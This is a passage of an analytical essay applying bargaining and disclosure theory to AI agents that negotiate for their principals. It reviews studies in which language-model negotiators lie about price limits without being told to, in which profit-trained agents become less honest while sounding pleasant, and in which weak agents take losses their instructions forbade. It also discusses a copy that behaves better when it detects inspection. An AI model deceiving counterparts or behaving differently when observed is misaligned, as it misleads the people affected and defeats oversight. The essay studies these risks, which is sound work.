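Myerson and Satterthwaite consider a seller and a buyer of one object. Each knows what the object is worth to itself but has only a probability distribution for its worth to the other, and the two values are independent. An ideal procedure would transfer the object whenever the buyer values it more, ensure that neither side gains by misreporting its value or expects to lose by taking part, and require no outside money. They show that in general no procedure can meet all of these conditions.

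It is hard to give both sides a reason to report their values honestly. Suppose the object is worth $80 to the buyer and $50 to the seller. A procedure could charge the buyer the $50 that the seller reported and pay the seller the $80 that the buyer reported. Neither side's report affects its own price, so neither has a reason to misstate its value. But the procedure pays out $30 more than it collects, which is the whole gain from the trade. Cheaper procedures either still need outside money or give up some worthwhile trades.

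If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best procedure without a subsidy completes a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. It misses about 44 percent of worthwhile trades, but most of these would produce small gains, so the loss is about 16 percent of the total possible gain. More intelligent delegates would face the same limit, because it comes from their incentives rather than how well they reason.

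The theorem applies only when there is real doubt about whether a trade is worthwhile, and the tough-or-soft example has no such doubt. An even split gives A and both kinds of B more than they expect from fighting, so a rule that disputes must settle at the agreed odds would prevent every fight. A would object to this rule because it can get at least 0.6 by making the final demand. The fight therefore results from both the private information and A's power to insist on more than an even split.

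A rule like this is harder to write when each side has private evidence about who would win, because the two sides have no agreed odds to settle at. Similar obstacles can arise in this case, but the theorem doesn't cover it, since evidence about A's strength is also evidence about what B can expect from a fight.

The 1983 result also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party whether or not it ends up with the object. Garratt and Pycia (2015) drop this assumption in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* and find that efficient trade is usually possible as long as preferences don't respond too strongly to the private information. Their finding may not help much with AI delegates, because a delegate scored on money closely fits the original assumption. Being able to check what the other side reports could help more, and the third step covers this.

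### How honestly current agents bargain

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over ten cheap goods such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a minimum. In each of up to six rounds, both submitted an offer and a message at the same time. If the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint, and if they never agreed, both got nothing. Sometimes both agents knew both limits, sometimes only one did, and sometimes each knew only its own. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, each against a copy of itself, in 320 negotiations per model.

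GPT-5.2 then read each conversation, knowing both limits, and scored the agents' honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. An honesty score of 2 meant keeping quiet about one's limit without lying, 1 meant making misleading but technically true claims, and 0 meant lying outright. Agents that knew both limits when the other side didn't had average honesty scores between 1.01 and 1.26, though nobody had told them to deceive. In one negotiation, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller named a minimum about $1 above its real one. Agents that didn't know both limits were slightly trusting, with credulity scores of 2.25 to 2.69, where 2 meant weighing claims critically. All these scores came from one model, which was also one of the five being tested, so the differences between models deserve less weight than the general pattern.

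Deception didn't get the better-informed side a larger share of the surplus, which is the gap between the two sides' limits. Theory predicts that this side should get most of the surplus, but with every model the less-informed side got more, by 17 to 41 percent of the surplus. When a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller knew the buyer's limit and the buyer didn't know the seller's, the buyer got 70 percent and the seller 29. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed agents drifted towards their uninformed opponents' opening offers, which would mean that the delegates misled each other without knowing how to profit from it.

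In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a buyer and a seller bargained over how much stock the buyer would order and what it would pay. Only the buyer knew whether customers would want about 80 units or about 40. This gave buyers a more specific reason to hide something, since one with high demand could hope for better terms by passing for one with low demand. According to the study's coding of the agents' reasoning, high-demand buyers imitated low-demand ones at an average rate of 14 percent, compared with 1 percent for the reverse. They did this least often when they were impatient, although the theory gives them the most reason to do it then. Sellers who made the first offer proposed an average of 60.5 units, about halfway between the two levels of demand. They could have learned more about the buyer's demand from an offer designed to appeal to only one kind of buyer.

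### Training a delegate to win

A firm that wants better terms could train its delegate by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that score higher. Miceli-Barone and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, a small model, and scored it by its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal.

Training made the agents less honest, although the reward didn't refer to deception. When only the buyer was trained, and it knew the seller's limit but the seller didn't know the buyer's, training moved the price in the buyer's favour by about 45 percent of the surplus and lowered the buyer's honesty by 0.35 points. With the roles reversed, training moved the price in the seller's favour by 35 or 47 percent of the surplus, depending on the training method, and lowered the seller's honesty by up to 0.72 points. In one version, the average price was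 above the buyer's maximum, so untrained buyers traded at a loss on average.

The researchers also trained a single model to play both roles against itself. The resulting pairs closed fewer deals than untrained pairs, and when only one side knew both limits, they lost up to 14 percent of the available surplus. As with the choice of biased leaders, toughness can benefit one side but leave both worse off if both choose it. Someone reading the messages might not notice the change, because the trained agents stayed blandly pleasant while their offers moved past what the other side could accept.

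Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, got a different result. They first trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. The larger model, acting as a seller to GPT-4.1, closed 97 percent of the worthwhile deals before this training and only 49 percent after it, though in most conditions imitation roughly doubled the model's share of the surplus. They then used reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, which raised the seller's deal rate to 99 percent and returned its share of the surplus to about where it had started.

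Both studies gave agents no reward for a failed deal, yet reinforcement learning made one set of agents tougher and the other more accommodating. The opponents may explain the difference, since holding out works better against an untrained small model that will go past its own limit than against GPT-4.1. The starting points also differed, because Bergemann and colleagues' agents had just learned to hold out. The same model walked away from half of its worthwhile deals at one stage of training and from almost none at the next, so a low breakdown rate for one version of a delegate is weak evidence about the next version.

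### Predicted breakdowns and plain mistakes

A missed deal may be the price of a sensible gamble, or it may be a blunder. Telling the two apart requires a benchmark for what competent bargainers would have done. The main experiments with untrained agents differ a good deal in this respect:

| Experiment | Is there always a deal that suits both sides? | What theory predicts | Worthwhile deals missed |
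|---|---|---|---|
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Yes, and one price suits every possible pair | No deal has to fail | 0 to 2.5% |
| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* | Yes | Agreement every time | 1.1% overall, none for the strongest models |
| Bergemann and colleagues | In 400 of 600 cases | Some deals fail | 2 to 14%, depending on model and role |

Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem never arose in the haggling over groceries. Sellers of rice had minimum prices between $1.20 and $2.10, and buyers had maximum prices between $2.10 and $3.00, so a price of $2.10 would have suited every pair. The agents' high deal rates show that they could close an easy deal despite the bluffing.

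In the stock negotiations, theory predicts that capable bargainers agree within two rounds, and in 1.25 rounds on average. The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the pairs agreed 98.9 percent of the time, but they took about three rounds and captured 95.4 percent of the surplus. Poor terms accounted for 63 percent of the shortfall and failed deals for 24 percent. The rest came from deals in which one side lost money. The theory predicts no failed deals, so each one was a mistake. The failure rate fell as models became more capable, from 3.2 percent in the weakest tier to zero in the strongest.

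Delay seemed to cause larger losses. The pairs kept only 66 percent of the surplus if each extra round shrinks the value of a deal by the amounts written into the agents' instructions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* treats this figure as a stress test, since a round between agents takes seconds. Losses from delay would matter more for delegates that bargain during a strike or shutdown.

Bergemann and colleagues come closest to the conditions of the theorem. They ran 15,000 negotiations over second-hand and retail goods between five models from 2025. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Neither side could be sure that any deal was worth making. For an item posted at $100 on the classifieds site Craigslist, the seller's minimum was between $30 and $45, while the buyer's maximum was between $20 and $105. Every seller could accept a flat price of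 $45, and about 89 percent of the worthwhile deals would close at that price, so on listings like this, private information need not prevent more than about a tenth of them. As buyers, OpenAI's o3 missed only 2 percent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.6 percent, which suggests that at least some of Gemini's failures were mistakes.

How these models bargained is a further reason for doubt. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and still closed the fewest deals. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum, well above the others, and then conceded enough to close 95.6 percent of its deals while taking 77 percent of the surplus. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if tough demands caused breakdowns. But o3 could lower its price after a refusal, which makes a high opening demand much less dangerous, and A can't do that in the tough-or-soft example.

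Counting breakdowns also misses deals that a delegate should have refused. In the 200 cases where no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 accepted a loss 11.5 percent of the time when selling to o3. In the stock negotiations, the weakest tier made loss-making deals 19 percent of the time, although its instructions forbade them. A tally of completed deals would count these as successes. A principal who loses money on such a deal may try to get out of it, which would reopen the dispute.

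### Better estimates and new secrets

People with the same evidence sometimes disagree about who would win, because of national pride or because the question is complicated. Fearon sets both reasons aside because they come from limits on reasoning, but AI delegates might reduce both problems. They could go through more evidence than a general staff or a legal team, and two delegates given the same evidence might reach similar estimates. Agreement between the estimates matters more for avoiding a fight than their accuracy. If both sides overestimate A's chance of winning at 70 percent, they still see a range of settlements that both prefer to fighting, but B gets a worse deal than it should.

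None of the price experiments tests this, because the agents received their limits in their instructions and had no odds to estimate. Better estimates of the odds also wouldn't remove the gamble in the tough-or-soft example, where A and B agree that the odds are even but fight because A doesn't know B's costs.

Delegates may also be more willing to agree than people are. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites a 2026 study by Kirshner and colleagues that found this, with the caveat that the deals may be less equal. In the tough-or-soft example, an accommodating delegate for B accepts demands that B would have fought over, which prevents a fight but may leave B unhappy with the deal.

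Despite these advantages, using a delegate adds a new uncertainty, because the other side doesn't know how capable the delegate is. In Project Deal, a demonstration by the AI company Anthropic, employees' agents traded real belongings, and the more capable agents got better prices. The choice of model also mattered a great deal in the stock negotiations. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, the buyer got 91 percent of the surplus, compared with 38 percent when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bargained with itself.

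The division also depended heavily on how patient the instructions told each agent to be. When the strongest models of different companies negotiated, the buyer got 81 percent if the instructions made it the patient side and 46 percent if they made the seller the patient side. Both agents knew these settings in the experiment, but a firm would normally keep its settings private and could change them between negotiations. A's estimate of q would then be based on experience with a delegate whose settings may have changed since.

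The uncertainty is worse if the delegate would also take part in the fight, for example by running a cyberattack or preparing a lawsuit. A new AI system is hard for outsiders to judge, as Japan's army was in 1904, and it can replace the previous one within months. Fearon adds that a rising state may seek a war to show it is stronger than others realise. A principal with a newly capable delegate could want to take one case to trial for a similar reason.

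In routine purchases, a failed deal does little harm and either side can revise its offer, so the benefits of better estimates and easier agreement seem likely to outweigh the harm from new secrets. This is less clear when a delegate makes final demands and its abilities help decide who would win a conflict.

### From prices to lawsuits and wars

In all of these experiments, neither agent gained or lost anything if the negotiation failed. The agents couldn't reject a poor offer and do better by fighting, as A can when B offers less than 0.4, and they had no costs of fighting to hide. A delegate that reaches a deal 99 percent of the time when failure earns it nothing might reject many more offers if it could fight instead, with an even chance of taking everything.

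The secrets were also simpler than those in a war or a lawsuit. A buyer who reveals the most they would pay may be charged more, but the goods are still worth the same. Revealing a war plan to an opponent can make winning less likely, which was part of Japan's problem. A buyer's maximum price also contains no information about the seller's costs, whereas one side's evidence about a trial should change what both sides expect from it.

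Price experiments are better evidence of how delegates behave than of how often disputes will break down. They give good reason to expect that a delegate will misstate its position without being told to, and that training for profit can make this worse. Neither finding depends much on the stakes, but breakdown rates do, so it would be a mistake to apply a figure of 1 or 2 percent to litigation or a border dispute.

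Some researchers have tested agents in settings closer to such disputes. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) puts agents in conflict games from the study of international relations and examines their private reasoning, but does not claim that they behave as states would. *TradeWar* (2026), which tests agents in trade negotiations, likewise describes its scope as bounded and non-predictive. The tough-or-soft game would also make a useful test. An experimenter could tell a delegate the odds and the costs, vary q, and see whether it stops demanding 0.8 once q passes 0.5. A delegate that kept demanding 0.8 until q reached 0.6 would be giving too little weight to its principal's costs or misjudging the risk.

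## Third step: decide what the delegates can reveal and prove

A learns nothing from B's claim to be tough because A can't check it. A could tell whether B is tough if B could prove its cost of fighting, for example by opening its accounts to an auditor both sides trust. In the earlier example, fighting costs B 0.1 of the stake if it is tough and 0.3 if it is soft. With proof, A would demand 0.6 from a tough B and 0.8 from a soft one. Either type of B would accept, so private information would no longer cause a fight.

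If B has a 30 percent chance of being tough, this raises A's average from 0.68 to 0.74. The extra 0.06 is the 0.2 a fight would have wasted times the 30 percent chance of a fight, and all of it goes to A. A tough B gets 0.4 whether it proves its cost or fights, and a soft B gets 0.2 either way, so B has no reason to pay for the audit. The ability to prove things will prevent fights only if the party with the proof gains by showing it.

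### How silence comes to signal weakness

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a party may reveal everything it knows without anyone requiring it to. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, set out what the argument needs. The party can hold evidence back but can't fake it. And in any group of types that stay silent, at least one would do strictly better if the other side knew which type it was. (A type is a possible version of a party, such as a tough B or a soft one.)

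Suppose B privately knows its chance of winning, which is equally likely to be 30, 50 or 70 percent. The whole prize is worth 1, each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, and the two sides have agreed to settle at the odds as A estimates them. If B stays silent whatever its chance, A estimates that chance at 50 percent and B gets 0.5. The strongest type of B would rather fight, since it expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting. If it can prove its strength, it does so and gets 0.7. A silent B must then be one of the two weaker types, so A's estimate falls to 40 percent. The middle type now gains by proving its strength too, since that gets it 0.5 instead of 0.4. Only the weakest type stays silent, so A can infer from silence that B's chance is 30 percent.

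Economists call this process unravelling. It prevents the fight with the strongest B, and A never has to ask for anything.

### Where unravelling stops

Unravelling fails if the strongest type gains nothing by proving its strength, as happens to a tough B when A makes a final demand. Ali and colleagues study games of this kind, including one in which a seller names a price to a buyer, and find that the informed party may disclose everything, nothing, or something true but vague.

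Vague evidence can even give B the whole gain. Suppose an auditor certifies every tough B and three in seven soft ones, and A knows this. A certified B is equally likely to be tough or soft, so A does equally well by demanding 0.6 or 0.8. Assume it demands 0.6. Any B without a certificate must be soft, so A demands 0.8. Nobody fights, and B's average rises from 0.26 to 0.32 while A's stays at 0.68. Ali and colleagues prove that when types vary continuously, voluntary disclosure can come arbitrarily close to any result such an auditor could achieve.

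They also find that being able to disclose can leave the informed party worse off. If B has a 60 percent chance of being tough, A demands 0.6 from either type and neither fights. Once B can prove its cost, A may treat silence as a sign of softness and demand 0.8 from any B that stays silent. A tough B loses nothing by disclosing, so it discloses. A soft B now gets 0.2 instead of 0.4, and B's average falls from 0.4 to 0.32.

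Several other things can stop unravelling:

- *Cost.* *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that full disclosure is possible only if disclosing is worth at least its cost to virtually every type. Even a small fee would deter a tough B that faces a final demand.
- *Missing evidence.* *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unravelling fails when nobody knows how much evidence a party has and the party can't prove that it has none. Suppose that half of the Bs in the example about odds have no means of proof. A then puts a silent B's chance of winning at 45 percent. The weakest type stays silent and gets 0.45 instead of 0.3, while the strongest type still fights if it can't prove its strength. This could be common among AI delegates, since some will have much better tools for proof than others.
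- *Few available responses.* *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) covers cases where the other side chooses among a few fixed actions. If A can only sue or drop the case, a strong B that A would leave alone anyway has no reason to distinguish itself from weaker ones.

The most serious obstacle for armed or litigating parties is that proving strength can expose a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example with two countries on the verge of war. Country 1 proposes a split of the disputed territory without knowing whether country 2's army is strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and country 1 doesn't know which. Country 1 would gain by attacking the right place but would lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it doesn't guess. Inspectors who assessed country 2's strength would also find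 the weak point. A strong country 2 therefore refuses inspection, and if country 1 thinks it unlikely enough that country 2 is strong, they go to war.

In the tough-or-soft example, suppose an inspection would let A do 0.15 of damage to a tough B. Even if A agreed to share the savings from peace and demand only 0.5, B would end up with 0.35, which is less than the 0.4 it expects from fighting. Clifton points out that unravelling would work again if a party could prove its strength without revealing its weak point. That can be hard, since an inspector who counts tanks also sees where they are.

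### When an informed and helpful AI does harm

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the ability to prove strength does much more harm. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. Each cell gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

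| What the attacker does | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Launches a major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Launches a minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Holds off | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

An attacker who can't tell which defender it faces gets an average payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking. So it launches a minor attack, and the defender gets a payoff of 2.

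Adding an AI that knows the defender's strength, can prove it publicly and acts in the defender's interest makes the defender worse off in this example. When the defender is strong, the AI proves it, the attacker holds off and the defender gets 3. When the defender is weak, the AI stays silent, but the attacker now takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, so the defender gets −10. The defender averages −3.5, even though the AI makes the best available choice each time. A binding promise to stay silent would restore the payoff of 2. Without a binding promise, the AI would have reason to reveal the defender's strength whenever the defender turned out to be strong.

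Private help can backfire too. In another of their examples, the defender can guess which of two states holds or decline to guess, and a wrong guess gives it a very low payoff. Without help, the defender declines, the attacker picks its best move against a defender who declines, and the defender gets a payoff of 3. If an AI privately tells the defender the answer, the defender guesses correctly. The attacker never sees the advice, but knowing that the AI exists is enough for it to expect a correct guess and switch to a move that leaves the defender with 2.

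Mattsson and colleagues built these games to prove that such harm is possible, and they don't estimate how common it is. But the examples are a good reason for a principal to set its delegate's disclosure rules before the delegate learns the facts. A loyal delegate that decides case by case will disclose whenever the news is good, so the other side will infer bad news when the delegate stays silent.

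### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution to the weak-point problem is conditional disclosure, in which a party reveals information only if the other side is bound to a stated use of it. Their game runs as follows:

1. Each player learns its own type, which can include its strength, costs and weak points. Everyone knows how likely each type is.
2. Each player submits a device without seeing the others' choices. A device is a binding rule that determines what the player will reveal, to whom, and what it will do. All of this can depend on which devices the others submit.
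3. The devices disclose types to one another according to their rules. A player can withhold its type but can't present a false one.
4. The devices act on what they have learned. They can also use a shared random signal, such as a public coin toss, to coordinate.

The device in the proof checks whether every other player has submitted the agreed device. If so, it reveals its player's type and carries out its part of an agreed plan. If one player has submitted something else, the other devices punish that player and reveal nothing to it, because a player who knew the others' weak points might do well despite the punishment. The devices check only which device each player submitted. If each had to predict whether the others would disclose, the predictions could depend on one another in an endless loop.

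Their main theorem is that these devices can support any achievable plan that gives every type of every player at least what it could expect under punishment. This includes efficient plans, which leave no alternative that all sides would prefer. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit on bargaining comes from the need to give each side a reason to report honestly, so it doesn't apply here, where reports are always true.

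In the tough-or-soft example, B's device could reveal B's cost and weak point only to a device that is bound to demand 0.5 from a tough B and not to exploit the weak point. A and a tough B would then each get 0.5 instead of 0.4.

The theorem doesn't determine which plan the players will choose. Even among efficient plans, A might average anything from 0.4 to 0.74, because B's device can threaten to refuse every demand if A doesn't sign up. A and B would therefore have to coordinate on a plan before any device could help them, a problem DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge.

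The other assumptions are also strong. Every player must be able to prove its exact type, bind itself completely and read the other players' devices. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that programs that read each other's code could approximate these devices, though the programs would be slightly exploitable. But they say that neither human institutions nor AI systems currently have the required transparency and commitment abilities. They offer the result as an ideal standard for agents that have no trusted third party.

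### What exists today

Firms already use a weak form of conditional disclosure, the non-disclosure agreement. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) explains why it often fails. The injured party has to detect the misuse, gather evidence and sue, and by then the other side has the secret. An inventor who expects this may not show the idea to an investor.

They propose that the two sides' AI agents bargain inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The inventor's agent shows the idea to the investor's agent. The hardware releases the idea and the payment together if both agents accept a price, and deletes everything if either walks away. In their model, an inventor who could earn only 40 percent of the idea's value working alone gets 70 percent by using the hardware.

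Such hardware is on the market, but it is not perfectly secure. Stephenson and colleagues, whose lead author works for the investment firm Pantera Capital, suggest splitting a secret between several hardware providers so that nobody can steal it unless the providers collude. By their formula, a secret worth up to $21 million is safe if three providers would have to collude, each has a 50% chance of being caught, and the penalty is $1 million. With one provider, the limit is $1 million. Such limits may be high enough for many commercial disputes, but a war plan could be worth more than any penalty a hardware company could pay. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers the hardware promising for checking how people use AI, but doubts whether its security assumptions are acceptable.

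In a dispute like A and B's, the hardware could read both sides' records and report only a settlement. A could infer from a demand of 0.5 that B is tough, but it wouldn't learn where B's weak point is.

Cryptography offers another partial tool, the commitment scheme. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes it as a way to fix a value now without showing it and prove later what it was. A delegate could use one to show that it chose its minimum price before hearing the first offer. DiGiovanni and Clifton also mention secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs.

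None of these tools can show that the inputs are true. An investor's agent can test an invention inside the sealed environment, but B could put false accounts into even a perfectly secure machine. Someone outside still has to vouch for the accounts, and in many disputes an ordinary auditor may be more important than the secure machine.

### Whether inspecting a copy would work

AI delegates might one day be able to prove more than their principals' records can. Clifton suggests that advanced AIs could let counterparts inspect copies of them. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a secure box in which copies of the agents read each other's full code and send out only the agreed results. If a copy tries to send anything that another agent has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

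B could hand over a mild copy of its delegate but deploy an aggressive one. An existing check called remote attestation partly addresses this problem. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, describes how hardware can prove that the correct, unmodified agent code is running on a genuine machine before anyone releases secrets to it. The principals could also give the key for signing settlements only to the delegate that passes this check, so that a substitute couldn't sign anything.

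But B doesn't need a key to start a fight. It could use the inspected delegate for the talks and prepare an attack with another system, and A would have to monitor all of B's computers to rule that out. Attestation is therefore more useful between firms that can enforce a signed contract than between states that can't. A copy might also notice that it is being inspected and behave better than it would elsewhere. DiGiovanni and Clifton design programs that can't tell whether they are in a simulation, but this may be much harder to guarantee for a language model.

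It is also unclear whether anyone could read a neural network's resolve (how hard it would fight) from even a perfect copy. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a network's commitments may be implicit in its millions of numerical settings, and that separately trained agents may not understand each other's commitments unless their developers cooperate. Clifton adds that resource-intensive simulations might be the only way to find out what very complex systems would do.

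A may not need to understand the network, and much of what matters in a dispute, such as budgets and legal evidence, isn't in it anyway. A could instead present the copy with a demand of 0.8 many times, in different circumstances, and see whether it refuses. If the deployed delegate behaves the same way and B can't overrule it, A has learned what it needs to know, even if B's principal would have given in. But this test works better for refusals than for wars, because nobody can be sure the copy believed the war was real.

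Timing may be the hardest problem. Clifton worries that early AGIs might be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can inspect one another or design more transparent successors. Even if they could design such successors, the delay might put them at a serious disadvantage. Principals can do some of this work for their delegates by hiring auditors, installing trusted hardware and withholding the authority to fight until both are in place. But a principal who fears falling behind may not want to wait, so this approach works best when both sides agree to wait.

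### What current agents do with proof and information

Secure hardware helps only if delegates respond sensibly to evidence that it is secure. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models answer an investor's questions about an invention. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it disclosed. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described an ordinary setting and 0.45 when it merely claimed that the agent was running on secure hardware. A successful hardware check raised the average only to 0.47, and a failed one cut it to 0.09.

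All ten models disclosed less after a failed check, but their responses to a successful one varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 71 percent. A delegate like GPT-4o would waste much of the benefit of the hardware. The effect of the claim alone is also worrying, because a dishonest counterpart could make it to get secrets out of a delegate. Bottazzi and Park only simulated the hardware and its checks. In their earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, agents formed fewer and weaker alliances when told they could negotiate in such a protected setting.

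Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested what agents do once they have information about the other side. They gave ten models different amounts of true information, so the agents did not choose whether to disclose it. In one test, a buyer and a seller haggled over a single item. With coarse information they knew only that some price would suit both, and with full information they knew each other's exact price limits.

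Full information often led to more agreements on more lopsided terms. When GPT-5.1 bargained with itself over four messages, the agreement rate rose from 70 to 93 percent. The balance of those agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24, on a scale where 1 is an even split and 0 means one side took everything. When the seller could make only one offer, its share rose from 69 to 97 percent. This is very close to what happens to B when A learns B's cost and makes a final demand. With six messages, though, full information improved the combined score for agreement and balance in seven of the ten models.

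Full information did more harm in auctions where three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price and couldn't revise it. Sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less, so trades that would have benefited both sides failed. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 95 percent of the possible gains when the agents knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, and 64 percent when they knew the exact figures. Nine of the ten models did worse with full information. Private information can't explain these failures, since every agent knew all the values and costs. They look more like the earlier case where both sides demand $65 and neither can back down.

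Who received the information also mattered. In a further test, agents traded quantities of two goods, either directly or through a mediator, another copy of the same model instructed to maximise their combined gain. Agents negotiating directly did better when they knew only which good the other side preferred. The mediator did best when it knew exactly how much each side valued both goods, and it came close to the maximum combined gain. Erdogan and colleagues caution that the mediator also had a different goal and procedure, so the information alone may not explain the difference. Still, the result favours arrangements in which delegates reveal their limits to a neutral program and the other side sees only the proposed settlement.

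## Fourth step: check how fast power can shift and who gains by striking first

Two sides can prove everything to each other and still fight if the facts they prove will soon be out of date. Suppose an audit shows that B is stronger today, but both sides know that A will have a much better delegate in six months. A would sign a settlement that favours B now but want to reopen it later, so B may prefer to fight while it still has the better odds.

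A side starts a preventive conflict because it expects to be weaker later. It starts a pre-emptive conflict because it expects an attack soon and would do better by moving first. Powell argues that both come from the same commitment problem.

### Fighting before the other side grows stronger

In Powell's account, two sides repeatedly divide a stake, such as the yearly income from a territory, and neither can commit itself to a future division. Either side can fight to lock in its expected share of all later income, but fighting destroys part of that income, and the amount each side could lock in changes over time. To avoid a fight, a side that is weak now but growing stronger has to offer its opponent at least what the opponent could get by fighting today. Much of that would have to come from later income, and by then the growing side will be strong enough to refuse to hand it over.

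Let the stake be worth 1 in each round, and let W be the value today of all the rounds together. The discount factor δ is the value today of receiving 1 in the next round. MA(t) and MB(t) are the totals that A and B could each expect from fighting in round t. A is the growing side. It can hand over the whole stake in the current round, but from the next round on it will never accept less than MA(t+1), so it can credibly promise B only what is left after that. B therefore fights if

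MB(t) > 1 + δ × [W − MA(t+1)].

Rearranging this gives Powell's inefficiency condition:

δ × MA(t+1) − MA(t) > W − [MA(t) + MB(t)].

The left side measures how much A's power grows between one round and the next. The right side is the bargaining surplus, meaning everything there is to divide minus what the two sides could secure by fighting. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than this surplus in a single round. If fighting destroys a fraction d of the stake, and both sides value the next round almost as much as this one, the condition reduces to

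shift × (1 − d) > d,

where the shift is the increase in A's chance of winning.

Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.4 now and will be 0.7 from the next round on, and fighting destroys 0.2 of the stake. The left side is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is more than 0.2, so B fights. By fighting now, B expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the stake per round. If B waits, A will be able to get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 by fighting, which leaves B with at most 0.44. Both sides would do better with a permanent even split than with a fight today, from which A expects only 0.32. But B can't trust A to accept 0.5 once A could get 0.56 by fighting.

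B can get 0.44 only if it makes the offers and gives A the least A would accept. If A makes the final demands, as in the tough-or-soft example, B will get just 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 after the shift, so it has much more reason to fight now.

With d at 0.2, any shift above 0.25 meets Powell's condition. If fighting destroys only 0.1 of the stake, a shift of about 0.11 is enough. Delegates could make lawsuits or cyberattacks cheaper to run, which would let smaller shifts in strength start a fight. A could avoid a fight by no longer growing once its chance of winning reached 0.65. Fearon notes that European states sometimes showed similar restraint, when a state that had gained territory allowed its rivals compensating gains. A delegate's principal could forgo an upgrade for the same reason, if the other side could check that it had.

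B may fear an attack, or only the terms it would have to accept in peacetime. *Putin's Preventive War* includes both fears in the logic of preventive war and finds Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine consistent with it. Its earlier examples include China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army, and Russia could not credibly promise to show restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this alone caused the war, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He thinks it made them more willing to risk war.

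### Whether faster bargaining helps

Two delegates could renegotiate every hour, so they might be able to turn one large shift in power into many harmless ones. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) describes the reasoning behind this hope, which is that a shift leads to war only if it happens too fast for the two sides to negotiate during it. If they can adjust as it happens, the rising side can extract a series of small concessions without a war.

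Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.7 in three rounds of 0.1 each. In each round, the shift times (1 − d) is 0.08, well below 0.2, so every round passes Powell's test. But if the three rounds take three hours, B gets at most 0.44 from then on, compared with 0.48 from fighting at the start. Even giving B the whole stake for those three hours would make almost no difference, so B fights in the first round. Passing the test in every round therefore doesn't guarantee peace, although failing it is enough to cause a fight.

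More calendar time does help, because A can pay B while it grows. Suppose B gets the whole stake until A's rise is complete, and let D be the value today of receiving 1 at that point. B's average from waiting is then

(1 − D) × 1 + D × 0.44,

which exceeds 0.48 once D falls below about 0.93. A's rise therefore has to take long enough to discount the future by about 7 percent. For parties that discount by 5 percent a year, that is about 17 months. At 10 percent a year, it is a little over eight months. This calculation extends Powell's model and doesn't appear in his article. It is also generous to peace, because it lets B set the terms throughout. If A makes the demands, the discount has to exceed 30 percent, which takes seven years or more at 5 percent a year.

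The delay also has to make the shift gradual. If A's chance of winning stayed at 0.4 for 17 months and then jumped to 0.7 on the day it launched a new system, B could collect A's payments and attack the day before the launch. Gradual growth prevents this because B's odds get worse with every month it waits. Releasing the new system's abilities in stages could therefore prevent a fight that postponing the launch might only delay.

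These results fit published work on long-term shifts in power. Krainin (2015) finds that a relatively slow shift can cause preventive war if it persists, and that the war may come after a delay. Someone who looked only at how much power shifted in a single round would miss both possibilities.

Small steps do work when the concessions themselves cause the shift. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over land that also makes its owner stronger. They never fight as long as a small transfer of land changes the odds of winning only slightly. The stronger side always asks for as much as it can get without making the other side better off fighting. Because the two sides control the pace, shorter rounds bring smaller transfers. In the three-round example, by contrast, A keeps getting stronger no matter what the delegates agree to.

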